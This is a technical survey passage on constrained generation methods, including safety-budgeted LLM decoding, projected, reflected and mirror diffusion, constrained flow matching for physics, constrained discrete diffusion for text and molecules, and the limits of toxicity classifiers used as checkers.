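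The theorem guarantees that if the best possible generation policy has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget almost surely, meaning with probability one. Any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected penalty infinite. The theorem therefore assumes that some policy never exceeds the budget, and it does not show how to find one. It also defines safety by the cost model, so it does not cover harm that the model misses.

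The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, so a response that has used up its budget cannot recover it. The cost model in the experiments violates this assumption, since several methods have average costs below zero, including −2.94 for InferenceGuard on one model. With negative costs, harmless text can restore budget that a harmful passage used up.

The working system only approximates the ideal policy. It generates 128 or more candidate continuations of 32 tokens, scores them, keeps the best quarter and repeats. A second network, the critic, can estimate whether a partial response will finish within the budget, much as FUDGE's classifier does. The system also replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one. If no candidate looks safe, the program tries again with different tokens, but on the last attempt it continues with the candidates it has, even if none looks safe.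 An error by the critic or an unlucky set of candidates can therefore produce a violation.

Ji and colleagues tested two models on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, while Beaver-7B-v3 did.

| Share of responses within budget | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 75.9% |
| Best-of-n with the same budget rule | 65.7% (n = 500) | 97.8% (n = 200) |
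| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.1% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 100% |

The improvement is large on both models, but about 9% of Alpaca's responses still exceeded the budget. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to an ideal policy that the search did not reach. With the critic, a response took 71 seconds on Alpaca instead of 1.1, and 39 seconds on Beaver instead of 1.2.

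The same cost model trained the critic, guided the search and measured the results, so the 100% figure shows only that the search reliably found responses this model accepts.

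## Projection inside continuous diffusion models

Masks and look-ahead estimates suit text generated one token at a time. An image, a wind field or a robot's path is a list of real numbers, and a diffusion model revises all of them at every step. With such data, a program can replace a sample that breaks a constraint with the nearest one that satisfies it, an operation called Euclidean projection. Methods for text diffusion adapt projection to token probabilities.

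### How projected diffusion works

Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, build projection into the sampling loop. Their method, PDM, leaves the trained network unchanged. The network supplies the score s(x, t), which is the direction in which the log-probability of a sample x rises fastest at noise level t. Each update is

x ← P( x + γ · s(x, t) + √(2γ) · ε ),

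where γ is the step size, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and P(y) is the feasible point nearest to y. In the experiments, the sampler makes 100 such updates at each of 10 noise levels, so it can project up to 1,000 times for one output.

The last operation is a projection, so the output is feasible whenever the program computes P correctly. However, the outputs may not follow the constrained target g.

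### Pile-up on the edge of a disc

Suppose the base model draws points in the plane from a standard Gaussian, and the feasible set is the disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Projection leaves points inside the disc unchanged and divides the coordinates of any other point by its distance from the origin. The point (3, 4) is at distance 5, so it moves to (0.6, 0.8).

A sample from the base model falls inside the disc with probability 1 − exp(−1/2), so the acceptance rate Z is about 0.393. The target g is proportional to the Gaussian density inside the disc. Projecting only once, at the end of sampling, moves the other 60.7% of samples onto the disc's boundary.

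| | Target g | One projection at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly on the circle | 0% | 60.7% |
| On the circle or within 0.01 of it | 1.5% | 61.3% |
| Average distance from the centre | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The distortion KL(q‖g) is infinite, because the projected distribution gives positive probability to a circle that has none under g.

Projecting after every update reduces the pile-up, since the noise added in the next update can move a point back inside. Running PDM's update for a long time with the exact score of this Gaussian leaves roughly 14% of points on the circle at a step size of γ = 0.01 and 1.5% at γ = 0.0001. The share shrinks with the square root of γ, so cutting the share tenfold takes steps about a hundred times smaller.

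Christopher, Baek and Fioretto instead justify PDM as optimization. As the noise fades, the update becomes gradient ascent on the log-probability, and they argue that samples converge to the most likely feasible point. In the disc, that point is the centre. A sampler that always reached it would return the same output every time, like the model in the first section that always emits text B. Noise prevents this in practice, but the argument is then no reason to expect samples from g.

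### When a program can find the nearest point

PDM's feasibility guarantee covers convex sets, meaning sets that contain the line segment between any two of their points. Every point outside a closed convex set has exactly one nearest point in the set, and a solver looking for it cannot get stuck at one farther away. For a disc, a box or a linear equation, a formula gives the nearest point exactly, apart from rounding.

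Other sets need an iterative solver. Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, extend PDM with one that minimizes

(distance moved)² + λ · v(y) + (μ/2) · v(y)²,

where v(y) measures how badly y violates the constraint. After each minimization, the program raises λ by μ · v(y) and tries again. It stops when v(y) falls below a tolerance or when it reaches an iteration limit.

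If a point is at distance 3 from the centre of the disc, with λ starting at 0 and μ fixed at 2, the first round moves it to distance 2, the second to 1.5 and the third to 1.25. The violation halves each round but never reaches zero. With a tolerance of 0.01, the program stops after eight rounds and returns a point just outside the disc. The published algorithm also raises μ, which speeds up convergence. An engineer can aim for a slightly smaller disc so that points with small errors still land inside the original, but an equation such as "total mass equals 5" has no interior to aim for.

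When the constraint set is non-convex, a solver may fail to find any point that satisfies the constraints. For example, if a robot's path runs through an obstacle, the solver has to move the path to the left or right of it, but can stop at a path that still collides and that no small change improves.

Convexity is not always necessary, though. In one of the experiments, each image shows the microstructure of a material and must have exactly K pores, where a pore is a pixel with a value below zero. This constraint is not convex, although Christopher, Cardei and colleagues call the problem convex. With two pixels and K = 1, the images (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are both feasible, but their average, (0, 0), has no pores. The program can still find the smallest change that gives exactly K pores by sorting the pixels and moving those closest to zero across the threshold.

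### Projecting at every step or once at the end

Projection can damage a sample, but a later denoising step can repair the damage. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto tested this on short videos of a falling ball. They trained on 1,000 examples with Earth's gravity, then required the ball to follow the path set by either Earth's gravity or the Moon's. The projection erases the ball and redraws it in the right place. Projecting only once, at the end, noticeably degraded the image. PDM placed the ball exactly. Its image quality was close to that of a conditional model, which takes the requirement as an input but never placed the ball exactly.

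The zero violation rate is unsurprising, because the program draws the ball at the position the checker tests. Image quality is the informative result. The researchers measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better.

The microstructure test gave a similar result. The training images were patches of a single microscope photograph, and only 7% of them were within five percentage points of 50% porosity. Filtering for an exact count among 65,536 pixels would be impractical. PDM met the requested count exactly and matched the conditional model's image quality. Projecting only once, at the end, made the images unusable.

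FID measures distance from the training data, so if few training images satisfy a constraint, enforcing it moves even a perfect sampler's output away from that data. A worse FID can therefore reflect the constraint itself, distortion added by the method, or both.

In a test on human motion, PDM required the lowest point of each figure to be at floor height. No figure sank into the floor or floated above it, but if the rule applies to every frame, it also prevents jumping. PDM's FID was 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a conditional model. PhysDiff, an earlier system that uses a physics simulator, had a better FID of 0.43 to 0.51 but did not eliminate sinking or floating. PDM took 682 seconds per sample, and the conditional model took 14.

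Repeated projection can distort sampling because early samples are mostly noise. In the disc example, suppose the sampler has added noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the noisy point is at distance 5. The best estimate of the clean point is at distance 5/26, or 0.19, well inside the disc. Projecting the noisy point to distance 1 pulls that estimate in to 0.04, even though nothing needed correcting. Christopher, Warner and Fioretto (2026), two of whom helped create PDM, write in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* that enforcing constraints on noisy states can bias sampling, and they project the predicted clean sample instead.

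PDM's performance also depends on the objective used to train its base model to denoise. With another common objective, its FID was 113.8 on the falling ball and 388.2 on the microstructures, where it produced no usable images.

### Robot paths

The path-planning experiment used a non-convex constraint. A model had to connect two points on a map without hitting obstacles, some of which were absent during training. In the table, "one projection" means a solver tries to repair the conditional model's finished path.

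| | PDM | Conditional model | Conditional model, one projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-free, map 1 | 100% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Collision-free, map 2 | 100% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Path length, map 1 | 2.21 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Path length, map 2 | 2.05 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Seconds per path | 383 | 0.56 | 106 |

The single projection did not raise the success rate, so spreading the corrections over the whole process clearly helped. But filtering is a strong alternative. In the time PDM takes to produce one path, the conditional model could make about 680 attempts, enough to find a collision-free path 99.9% of the time even on a problem where only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto note that they ran the projections on ordinary processors and had not optimized the code.

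Planning for several robots is harder because they must also avoid each other. Christopher, Cardei and colleagues ran ten test cases per configuration. On maps modelled on real workplaces, their method succeeded in 100% of cases with three robots, 96% with six and 93% with nine. Two earlier diffusion planners succeeded in 60% with three robots, and the better of them in 45% with nine. The 7% failure rate with nine robots shows that the solver's projection can fail. The constraint, as written, also applies only at recorded time steps, so two robots could collide between steps.

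### Reflection, mirror maps and barriers

Some methods avoid projection by changing how samples move. *Reflected Diffusion Models* (Lou and Ermon, 2023) makes samples bounce off the boundary. If a point in the disc is at distance 0.95 from the center and its next step would take it straight outward to 1.05, projection would leave it on the edge at 1.00. Reflection returns it to 0.95, so points do not accumulate on the circle. As the steps shrink, the two rules converge to the same process, which is why smaller steps reduced the pile-up described earlier.

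Reflection applies during training as well as sampling. *Statistical guarantees for denoising reflected diffusion models* (2024) describes noising and denoising processes that are both confined to a bounded domain. The network therefore learns from noisy samples that all obey the constraint, but the method cannot simply be applied to an existing model. *Reflected Flow Matching* (2024) adds that the calculations can depend on the domain's shape and require truncating an infinite series. This is manageable when each pixel value must stay within a fixed range, but not for an arbitrary set of safe robot paths.

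A mirror map stretches the feasible set until it fills the whole space. For the disc, one such map sends a point x to

y = 2x / (1 − ‖x‖²),

where ‖x‖ is its distance from the centre. Distance 0.5 becomes 1.3, 0.9 becomes 9.5 and 0.99 becomes 99.5. Engineers train an ordinary diffusion model on the stretched data, let it generate any y, and apply the inverse map. Every result lies inside the disc, so the guarantee holds by construction and sampling needs no corrections. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mirror Diffusion Models for Constrained and Watermarked Generation*, give efficient maps for balls and for simplices, the sets of non-negative numbers that sum to one. They report better results than reflected models on both. The method needs a map that a program can invert, and a new constraint needs a new map and new training.

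A third approach, from robotics, is the barrier function, which limits how fast a sample may approach the boundary. If h is the clearance between a robot and an obstacle, h may not shrink faster than α · h, where α is a chosen constant. With α = 2 per second, a robot half a metre away may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and one 10 centimetres away at up to 0.2 metres per second. In a diffusion planner, the same rule can limit how far each denoising step moves a path, and a small optimization finds the permitted step closest to the network's original step.

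In continuous time, a path that starts in the safe region stays there. But diffusion starts from noise, so most paths begin outside it and need an extra rule to bring them in before sampling ends. Large steps can overshoot the boundary, and with several obstacles there may be no step that satisfies every constraint.

### Constraints on a decoded image

Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, runs diffusion on a compressed list of numbers called a latent. A second network, the decoder, turns the finished latent into an image. A constraint on the image therefore has no simple description in the latent space, where sampling takes place.

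The feasible output nearest to a decoded sample can be one that the decoder cannot produce. Suppose the latent is one number z, the decoder outputs the pair (z, z²), and the second number may not exceed 0.25. The latent z = 1 decodes to (1, 1). The nearest feasible output is (1, 0.25), but no latent decodes to it. The nearest feasible latent is z = 0.5, which decodes to (0.5, 0.25).

Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, correct the latent indirectly. At each denoising step, they decode the latent, measure the violation in the image and adjust the latent slightly to reduce it, repeating until the combined penalty for violation and distance moved falls below a tolerance. The researchers acknowledge that this is not generally a projection of the latent. Their guarantee comes from a final projection of the decoded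 image, which can produce something the decoder never would, like (1, 0.25) above. They also tried projecting the decoded image and encoding it again, but the results strayed far from the training data.

The experiments show that meeting the constraint depends heavily on that final projection. Microstructures have one, and every generated image had the required porosity. A text-prompted model had a very good FID of 10.8 but came within 10% of the target porosity only 31.6% of the time. PDM, which works directly on pixels, had an FID more than twice that of the models that use latents.

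The second task was to design a cellular material that responds to compression in a specified way. Only an engineering simulator could check a design, and it gave no gradients, so the program simulated ten slightly altered versions of each design to estimate which changes would help. Five rounds of this took about two and a half minutes. The mean squared error fell to 1.4, from 6.4 for the best earlier method, and the share of physically invalid shapes fell from 20% to 5%. Zampini and colleagues extend their guarantee to this experiment, but the guarantee requires a projection onto the set of designs that pass the simulator's check, and their program only approximates that projection.

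In the third task, a model trained on images of Mickey Mouse and of Jerry from *Tom and Jerry* had to avoid drawing Mickey Mouse. A classifier with just over 87% accuracy served as the surrogate. Steering with it cut the share of Mickey Mouse images from 33% to 10%, and FID rose from 61.2 to 65.1. The program intervened only in the early steps, so nothing prevented the character from reappearing later.

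### Physical laws and the 2026 retests

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion in which a network gives each sample a velocity, and the sampler follows it from noise to data. Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching*, use it to generate solutions of physical equations. Their method, PCFM, enforces requirements such as a given starting state or conservation of mass. Each step has four parts:

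1. The program follows the velocity to the end to predict the finished sample.
2. It moves the prediction toward the feasible set, treating the constraint as if it were linear.
3. It draws a straight line from the original noise to the corrected prediction and takes the point on it for the next time step.
4. If needed, it adjusts that point a little to reduce the predicted violation.

If the finished sample still violates the constraint by more than a tolerance, a solver projects it. PCFM handles only equations, not inequalities.

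Utkarsh and colleagues tested PCFM on five problems and reported a constraint error of zero, to machine precision, on all of them. PCFM also came closer to the true solutions than the unconstrained model did. On the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, the error in the average solution fell from 0.165 to 0.046. This comparison favours PCFM because the test required a particular starting state, which the unconstrained model was not given.

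Two papers from 2026 report less favourable results from new runs of PCFM. When Christopher, Warner and Fioretto repeated the Navier–Stokes test, PCFM satisfied the constraints, but its error in the average was 0.288, compared with 0.198 for the unconstrained model. Its error in the spread of the solutions was 0.190, compared with 0.042. On another problem, a reaction–diffusion equation, PCFM still beat the unconstrained model on both measures.

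*MintFlow* (Park, Kan and colleagues, October 2026) compared 1,000 samples per method on two equations. It measured the distance between each method's samples and a set of numerical solutions. It also measured simulation error by running a conventional solver from each generated sample's starting state and comparing the output with the sample.

| | Unconstrained | PCFM | MintFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
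| Heat: constraint error | 0.0052 | 0.00000013 | 0.0000036 |
| Heat: distance from solutions | 0.049 | 0.449 | 0.015 |
| Heat: simulation error | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.012 |
| Reaction–diffusion: constraint error | 1.9 | 0.0000081 | 0.00032 |
| Reaction–diffusion: distance from solutions | 0.021 | 0.165 | 0.019 |
| Reaction–diffusion: simulation error | 0.036 | 0.228 | 0.026 |

PCFM's samples satisfied the listed constraints almost perfectly but followed the underlying equation six to eight times worse than samples generated without constraints. ECI, an older projection method, had nearly identical scores. Park and colleagues took the required starting states from the unconstrained model's samples, which helps that model on the distance measure. This choice does not explain the difference in simulation error, because that measure compares each sample with a solution from the sample's own starting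 state.

MintFlow, an alternative from Park and colleagues, makes a small change to a sample partway through generation, then lets the original flow finish. It uses a linear approximation to choose the smallest change that should bring the final violation to zero. Because the network completes the sample, the result stays closer to what the network learned. When Park and colleagues made the change later in generation, the method behaved more like direct projection and could drift further from the base model. However, MintFlow's constraint errors are larger than PCFM's. On the heat equation, PCFM's average error would meet a tolerance of one in a million, but MintFlow's would not.

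Christopher, Warner and Fioretto respond to the same weakness with retraining. They attribute the loss of quality to training the network to predict samples that are good before projection, although users see them afterwards. Their method includes the projection in training, so the network learns to make predictions that are still good once projected. On a microstructure task, the retrained model, PDM and PCFM all met the porosity target exactly. Their prediction errors were 0.369, 0.432 and 0.500, compared with 0.451 for the unconstrained model, so only PCFM lost accuracy. On wind fields with a required correlation between locations, retraining reduced the violation from 0.0027 with PDM to 0.00036. On Navier–Stokes, even the retrained model was less accurate than the unconstrained one.

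## Projection and search inside discrete diffusion models

A discrete diffusion model computes a probability for every token at every position. To move a text toward a constraint, a program can shift those probabilities, or it can swap tokens and check the result. It cannot adjust the tokens themselves by small amounts, as it could an image's pixels, because there are no values between one token and another.

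### Working on the whole sequence

A masked diffusion model starts with a mask symbol at every position. At each step, the network predicts a distribution over tokens for each masked position, and the sampler fills in some of those positions. Filling the remaining positions with their most likely tokens gives a complete draft at any stage. A toxicity classifier or chemistry program that needs a full sequence can score this draft, and the sampler can then change any part of it.

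Suppose the third-to-last word of a sentence must be "mankind". A left-to-right model has to predict when only three words remain. With a diffusion model, the program finds the third-to-last word in the draft and changes it to "mankind".

The early drafts are poor, however. Without a prompt, the first draft reflects little more than which tokens are common. Standard masked models also never revise a token once it is revealed, so an early mistake can be as permanent as in an autoregressive model. Models that start from random tokens can still change them later.

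### How Constrained Discrete Diffusion works

Constrained Discrete Diffusion (CDD), the method of Cardei and colleagues, adds a projection after each denoising step. Let x′ be the model's table of token probabilities, with one row per position. CDD looks for the table y that minimizes

KL(x′‖y), provided that the most likely tokens in y form a text that meets the constraint.

In the first section, we used KL divergence to compare whole output distributions, and the constrained target g was the closest feasible one. Here we use it to compare two tables for a single sample. CDD moves each bad draft to a nearby acceptable one, while g excludes bad texts, so we have no reason to expect CDD's outputs to follow g.

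Choosing the most likely token is a problem for gradient methods, because a small change in the probabilities usually has no effect on the choice and occasionally flips it. CDD therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the choice with a blend of tokens whose weights change smoothly with the probabilities. It adds random noise to each log-probability, divides by a temperature and applies the softmax. A lower temperature brings the blend closer to a single token. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.98 and 0.02 at 0.1.

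The surrogate scores this blend of tokens, and v(y) is the amount by which the score exceeds the limit. The program then minimizes the same kind of sum as the previous section's solver, called an augmented Lagrangian, with KL divergence as the distance:

KL(x′‖y) + λ · v(y) + (μ/2) · v(y)².

Each round again takes one or more small gradient steps on y, raises λ, and increases μ up to a maximum. But λ now rises by μ times the violation of the decoded text, which is made of the most likely tokens.

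The loop should stop once the decoded text violates the limit by less than a tolerance. The published pseudocode has this test backwards and continues only while the violation is below the tolerance.

### One projection in numbers

Suppose a draft reads "My neighbor is an ___", and the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.7 and "artist" 0.3. The surrogate scores the finished sentence 0.9 with "idiot" and 0.1 with "artist", and the limit is 0.25. For simplicity, the example leaves out the noise, sets the temperature to 1, scores a blend of the two words by averaging their scores, and takes one gradient step and doubles μ each round. The starting values λ = 0 and μ = 1 and the step size of 0.2 come from CDD's toxicity experiment.

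The blend scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, which is 0.41 over the limit. If a is the probability of "idiot", the gradient with respect to its log-odds is

(a − 0.7) + (λ + μ · v) · 0.8 · a · (1 − a) = 0 + 0.41 × 0.168 = 0.069.

The step lowers the log-odds by 0.2 × 0.069, or 0.014, which reduces a from 0.700 to 0.697. The decoded text still contains "idiot" and is 0.65 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.65 and μ to 2.

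| Round | λ | μ | Probability of "idiot" after the step | Decoded word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.697 | idiot |
| 2 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.687 | idiot |
| 3 | 1.95 | 4 | 0.660 | idiot |
| 4 | 4.55 | 8 | 0.599 | idiot |
| 5 | 9.75 | 16 | 0.461 | artist |

The program stops after round 5 because the decoded text scores 0.1. The constraint applies only to the most likely tokens, so a sampler that drew from the final probabilities would still write "idiot" 46% of the time. Cardei and colleagues assume greedy decoding, which would write "artist".

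In the real experiment, the surrogate is a neural network with 1.3 billion parameters that processes the whole text, so progress is less predictable. Christopher and colleagues, whose neuro-symbolic system uses the same projection, suggest stopping when the text passes the real test. The surrogate would then only supply gradients, so its errors could slow the loop but not end it too early.

### What the convergence theorem covers

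CDD's convergence theorem has two main assumptions. The feasible set must be prox-regular, which roughly means that any point close enough to the set has a single nearest point in it. The model's score, the gradient that drives each denoising step, must also never exceed some length G. If the steps are small enough, the theorem bounds the distance D between the sample and the feasible set:

next D ≤ (1 − α) · D + α² · G²,

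where α is proportional to the step size. (The α in the last term belongs to a neighboring step.) With α = 0.1 and G = 1, the bound falls from 1 to 0.41 after 10 steps and 0.105 after 50, but it never goes below 0.1. Smaller steps lower this floor and take longer to approach it.

D is the distance just before each projection, so the theorem describes how much each projection must correct. The proof assumes that every projection succeeds. It also relies on a gradient formula that holds for squared Euclidean distance but not for KL divergence.

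Even a simple rule about tokens can violate the first assumption. Suppose exactly one of two positions must hold the token A, and each position currently gives A a probability of 0.51. Lowering either probability below 0.5 fixes the text, and both changes are the same size, so there are two nearest solutions. The tie remains however close both probabilities are to 0.5, so the set is not prox-regular. Nobody has shown that the assumption holds for a neural toxicity score.

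CDD therefore does not guarantee by construction that its output meets the toxicity constraint. The program allows at most 1,000 rounds of 10 gradient steps per projection, and if it reaches that cap, the text it returns may still violate the constraint. The zero violations that Cardei and colleagues report are an experimental result.

### Projections that need no gradients

For some constraints, CDD can compute the correction directly. To count the letters in a word, it uses an ordinary program that finds the total and makes the correct numeral the most likely token. When a word must appear at a given position, the program finds the token matching that position and puts the word there. Zero violations are therefore unsurprising, as with the falling ball in the previous section.

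The novelty constraint requires a molecule that is not in a database. CDD finds a replacement with best-first search, which always extends the partial sequence with the lowest penalty so far. A sequence's penalty is the sum, over its positions, of the difference in probability between the most likely token and the chosen one.

Suppose a three-symbol molecule has these probabilities:

| Position | Most likely symbol | Alternative | Cost of switching |
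|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C (0.80) | N (0.20) | 0.60 |
| 2 | C (0.60) | O (0.40) | 0.20 |
| 3 | O (0.55) | N (0.45) | 0.10 |

The first complete sequence is CCO (ethanol), at 0. If the database contains it, the search moves on to CCN at 0.10, and if that is also known, to COO at 0.20. The program returns the first sequence that the database lacks, makes its symbols the most likely ones, and adds it to the database to prevent repeats.

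Costs are never negative, so the first unseen sequence the search finds has the lowest cost. Because the database is finite, the search always succeeds given enough time and memory, unless the database contains every possible sequence. This is a much stronger guarantee than CDD has for toxicity. But novelty is a poor guide to whether a molecule is useful. COO, for example, is methyl hydroperoxide, an explosive.

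The penalty for a replacement also differs from the KL divergence in CDD's definition of a projection. Switching from a probability of 0.50 to 0.40 carries the same penalty as switching from 0.11 to 0.01, although the second replacement is far less plausible.

### Repairing unwanted substructures

Christopher and colleagues combined the novelty search with five of the BRENK filters, which flag molecular fragments that chemists associate with toxicity or other problems. When RDKit, the chemistry toolkit, flags a fragment, the program applies a repair written for that fragment. For example, it tries to turn an aldehyde into an alcohol or a methyl ketone, and to enlarge a three-membered ring by inserting a carbon atom. If the first repair fails, it tries a cruder one, such as breaking the ring open.

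| | Base diffusion model | Filter repairs | Repairs and novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of each filter | 8.0–16.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Valid molecules that are not novel | 70.8% | 51.2% | 1.4% |
| Novel molecules that pass all five filters | 132 | 392 | 474 |

The combined system still produced some molecules that were not novel, possibly because one correction can undo another. Changing a triple bond to a double bond can turn an unseen molecule into one from the training set. It can also create an isolated double bond, which another filter forbids. Christopher and colleagues call molecules that pass the five filters "non-toxic", but the filters cover only the five most frequent alerts from a longer list.

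### Searching with the real checker

SearchDiff, from *Search-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models for Constrained Generation*, needs neither a surrogate nor hand-written repairs. It only needs a program that measures how badly a complete sequence violates the constraints. Each denoising step works as follows:

1. The sampler draws one or more complete candidates from the model's predictions and keeps the one with the smallest violation.
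2. It tries every allowed change of a single token and makes the one that reduces the violation most.
3. It repeats step 2 until no change helps or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
4. It reveals some of the masked positions, using the tokens from the improved candidate.

The paper's target is g, but the algorithm always selects the candidate with the smallest violation, so it is closer to best-of-n than to rejection sampling. Its single-token changes can also produce sequences to which the model assigns very low probability.

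| Task | Base diffusion model | SearchDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Peptides that meet all constraints, out of 1,024 | 531 | 1,024 |
| Transfer RNAs that meet all constraints, out of 1,024 | 25 | 719 |
| Sudoku puzzles solved | 93.2% | 96.5% |
| Logic puzzles (SAT) solved | 9.6% | 76.0% |

The first two rows are averages over five runs and count only new, distinct sequences. In every run, all 1,024 peptides met the constraints: 10 to 50 amino acids, a net charge between +2 and +9, and at least 30% hydrophobic residues. Swapping one amino acid can bring the charge or the hydrophobic share closer to its target, so the search can approach a valid sequence one swap at a time.

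Transfer RNA, which cells use to build proteins, has to fold into a particular shape held together by paired bases, so changing one base may help only if its partner changes too. About 57 of the 305 failures were duplicates or known sequences, so the structural constraints caused most of the failures.

A small logic puzzle shows how the search gets stuck. Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1, and three conditions must hold:

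(x or not y), (not x or y), (x or y).

With x = y = 0, only the third condition fails. Changing x alone makes the second fail instead, and changing y alone makes the first fail. Neither change reduces the number of failures, so the search stops, even though x = y = 1 satisfies every condition.

The SAT puzzles in the experiment had only seven variables, so a program could try all 128 possible answers. The 24% failure rate therefore reflects the search method more than the size of the problem. Ordinary GPT-2 models trained on the same task solved 86% to 94% of the puzzles.

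### Steering toward a running total

*Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Tomasi, Moor and colleagues, 2026) handles constraints that add up token by token, such as "at least ten ocean words in a story". Each token j has a contribution bⱼ, here 1 for an ocean word and 0 for any other. The sampler multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ · bⱼ) and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1, which is equivalent to adding λ · bⱼ to the token's score before the softmax. With λ = 3, an ocean word with probability 0.01 rises to about 0.17.

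The multiplier λ depends on progress toward the required word count. A 256-token story that needs ten ocean words should have, on average, 3.9 of them after the sampler has revealed 100 tokens. With a sensitivity setting η of 0.5, λ is 2.6 times its starting value if the story has only two at that point, and about a third of its starting value if it has six.

Tomasi and colleagues prove a bound on the expected violation, and raising η tightens it. But their constraint applies to the average total, which would meet the target if half the stories had no ocean words and the other half had twenty. The method also needs a contribution for each token, which a toxicity score for a whole text doesn't provide.

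The researchers generated 1,000 children's stories with each setting. The last column shows how far word frequencies moved from the base model's, measured by KL divergence.

| | At least ten ocean words | Average number | Change in word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fixed λ | 81.9% | 19.2 | 0.71 |
| λ follows progress, η = 2 | 92.1% | 11.0 | 0.42 |
| λ aims at the full total from the start, η = 0.5 | 100% | 21.4 | 0.89 |

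The last setting had no violations, but its stories contained about twice as many ocean words as required and differed most from the base model's. On the harder task of generating molecules above a certain weight, the main method raised the success rate from 29.4% to only 48.5%.

For applications that require strict feasibility, Tomasi and colleagues suggest adding rejection sampling or a check afterwards. At these success rates, filtering would take about 1.1 draws per accepted story and 2.1 per accepted molecule, compared with about 200 and 3.4 for the base model. Steering reduces the number of draws, but the guarantee comes from the filter, as with GUARD in the third section.

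### Refusing invalid edges

A molecule can also be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. *Generative Modelling of Structurally Constrained Graphs* (Madeira, Vignac and colleagues, 2024) presents ConStruct, which guarantees certain properties of such graphs by construction. During training, the noise process only deletes edges, so generation starts with no edges and adds them over many steps. At each step, the model proposes new edges, and the program inserts them one at a time in random order, skipping any that would break the constraint.

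Suppose the graph must not contain a ring, and it already connects A to B and B to C. If the model proposes the edges C–D and D–A, the program accepts whichever comes first and rejects the other because it would close a ring.

This method works for properties that still hold when any edge is deleted, such as having no rings or having at most four bonds per atom. The empty graph satisfies the constraint, and every accepted edge preserves it, so no intermediate or final graph can violate it. Every acceptable graph can also be reached through acceptable intermediate graphs. The program never needs to retest a rejected edge, because the graph only gains edges.

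The method cannot require a graph to be connected, since deleting an edge can split it in two. Researchers also lose the usual bound on the probability that the model assigns to a graph, because the method rejects some edges, and which ones it rejects depends on the order of insertion.

In *Ring-constrained Molecular Graph Generation with Diffusion Models*, Rigoni, İşlek and Navarin use this approach to limit the number or length of rings in a molecule. They count every closed loop, so two rings that share a bond count as three because their outer edge also forms a loop. For each limit, they generated 50,000 molecules and found no violations.

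Their ring counts also let us compare the method with the constrained target. The "target g" columns below follow from the base model's counts.

| Rings | Base model | At most 1: refusing bonds | At most 1: target g | At most 3: refusing bonds | At most 3: target g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 21.6% | 11.0% | 13.2% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 89.0% | 78.4% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
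| 3 | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 38.5% | 30.1% |
| 4 or more | 16.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A molecule that would have formed more rings than allowed stops at the limit, so too many molecules have exactly the maximum number, much as projection leaves too many points on the edge of a disc. Filtering would avoid this distortion with little extra sampling. About 51% of the base model's molecules have at most one ring and 83% have at most three, so a filter would need an average of only 2.0 draws per accepted molecule for a one-ring limit and 1.2 for a three-ring limit.

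## Whether the checker measures the property that matters

Every method so far enforces whatever the checker computes. The value of that depends on how closely the checker matches the intended property.

| Constraint | What the checker computes | How a passing output can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words, or valid JSON | The rule itself | Only through a software bug |
| Not in a given database | Whether the entry is there | It is a trivially altered copy |
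| Easy to synthesize | A formula based on common fragments and complexity | No chemist can make it |
| Not toxic | A neural network's prediction of human ratings | Readers find it hostile |

A reader can work out a formula's weak points in advance, but nobody can list all of a classifier's errors, because they depend on its training texts. Even an exact test can measure the wrong property. A molecule can pass all five fragment filters that Christopher and colleagues used and still be poisonous.

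### How toxicity classifiers are trained

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was the standard tool for nearly a decade. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

To build such a classifier, engineers collect online comments and pay people to label them as toxic or not. A neural network then learns to predict the labels. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier this way in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. The target for each comment was the fraction of annotators who called it toxic, so if three out of ten did, the target was 0.3. The score therefore estimates how likely people are to call a text toxic, and a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one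 that scores 0.5.

Hartmann and colleagues found several problems with treating Perspective's score as a measurement. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but its instructions let annotators apply the label if either part was true. Jigsaw also adjusts the scores to a test set in which half the comments are toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in that set, it means only about a 16% chance in a collection where 2% of texts are toxic.

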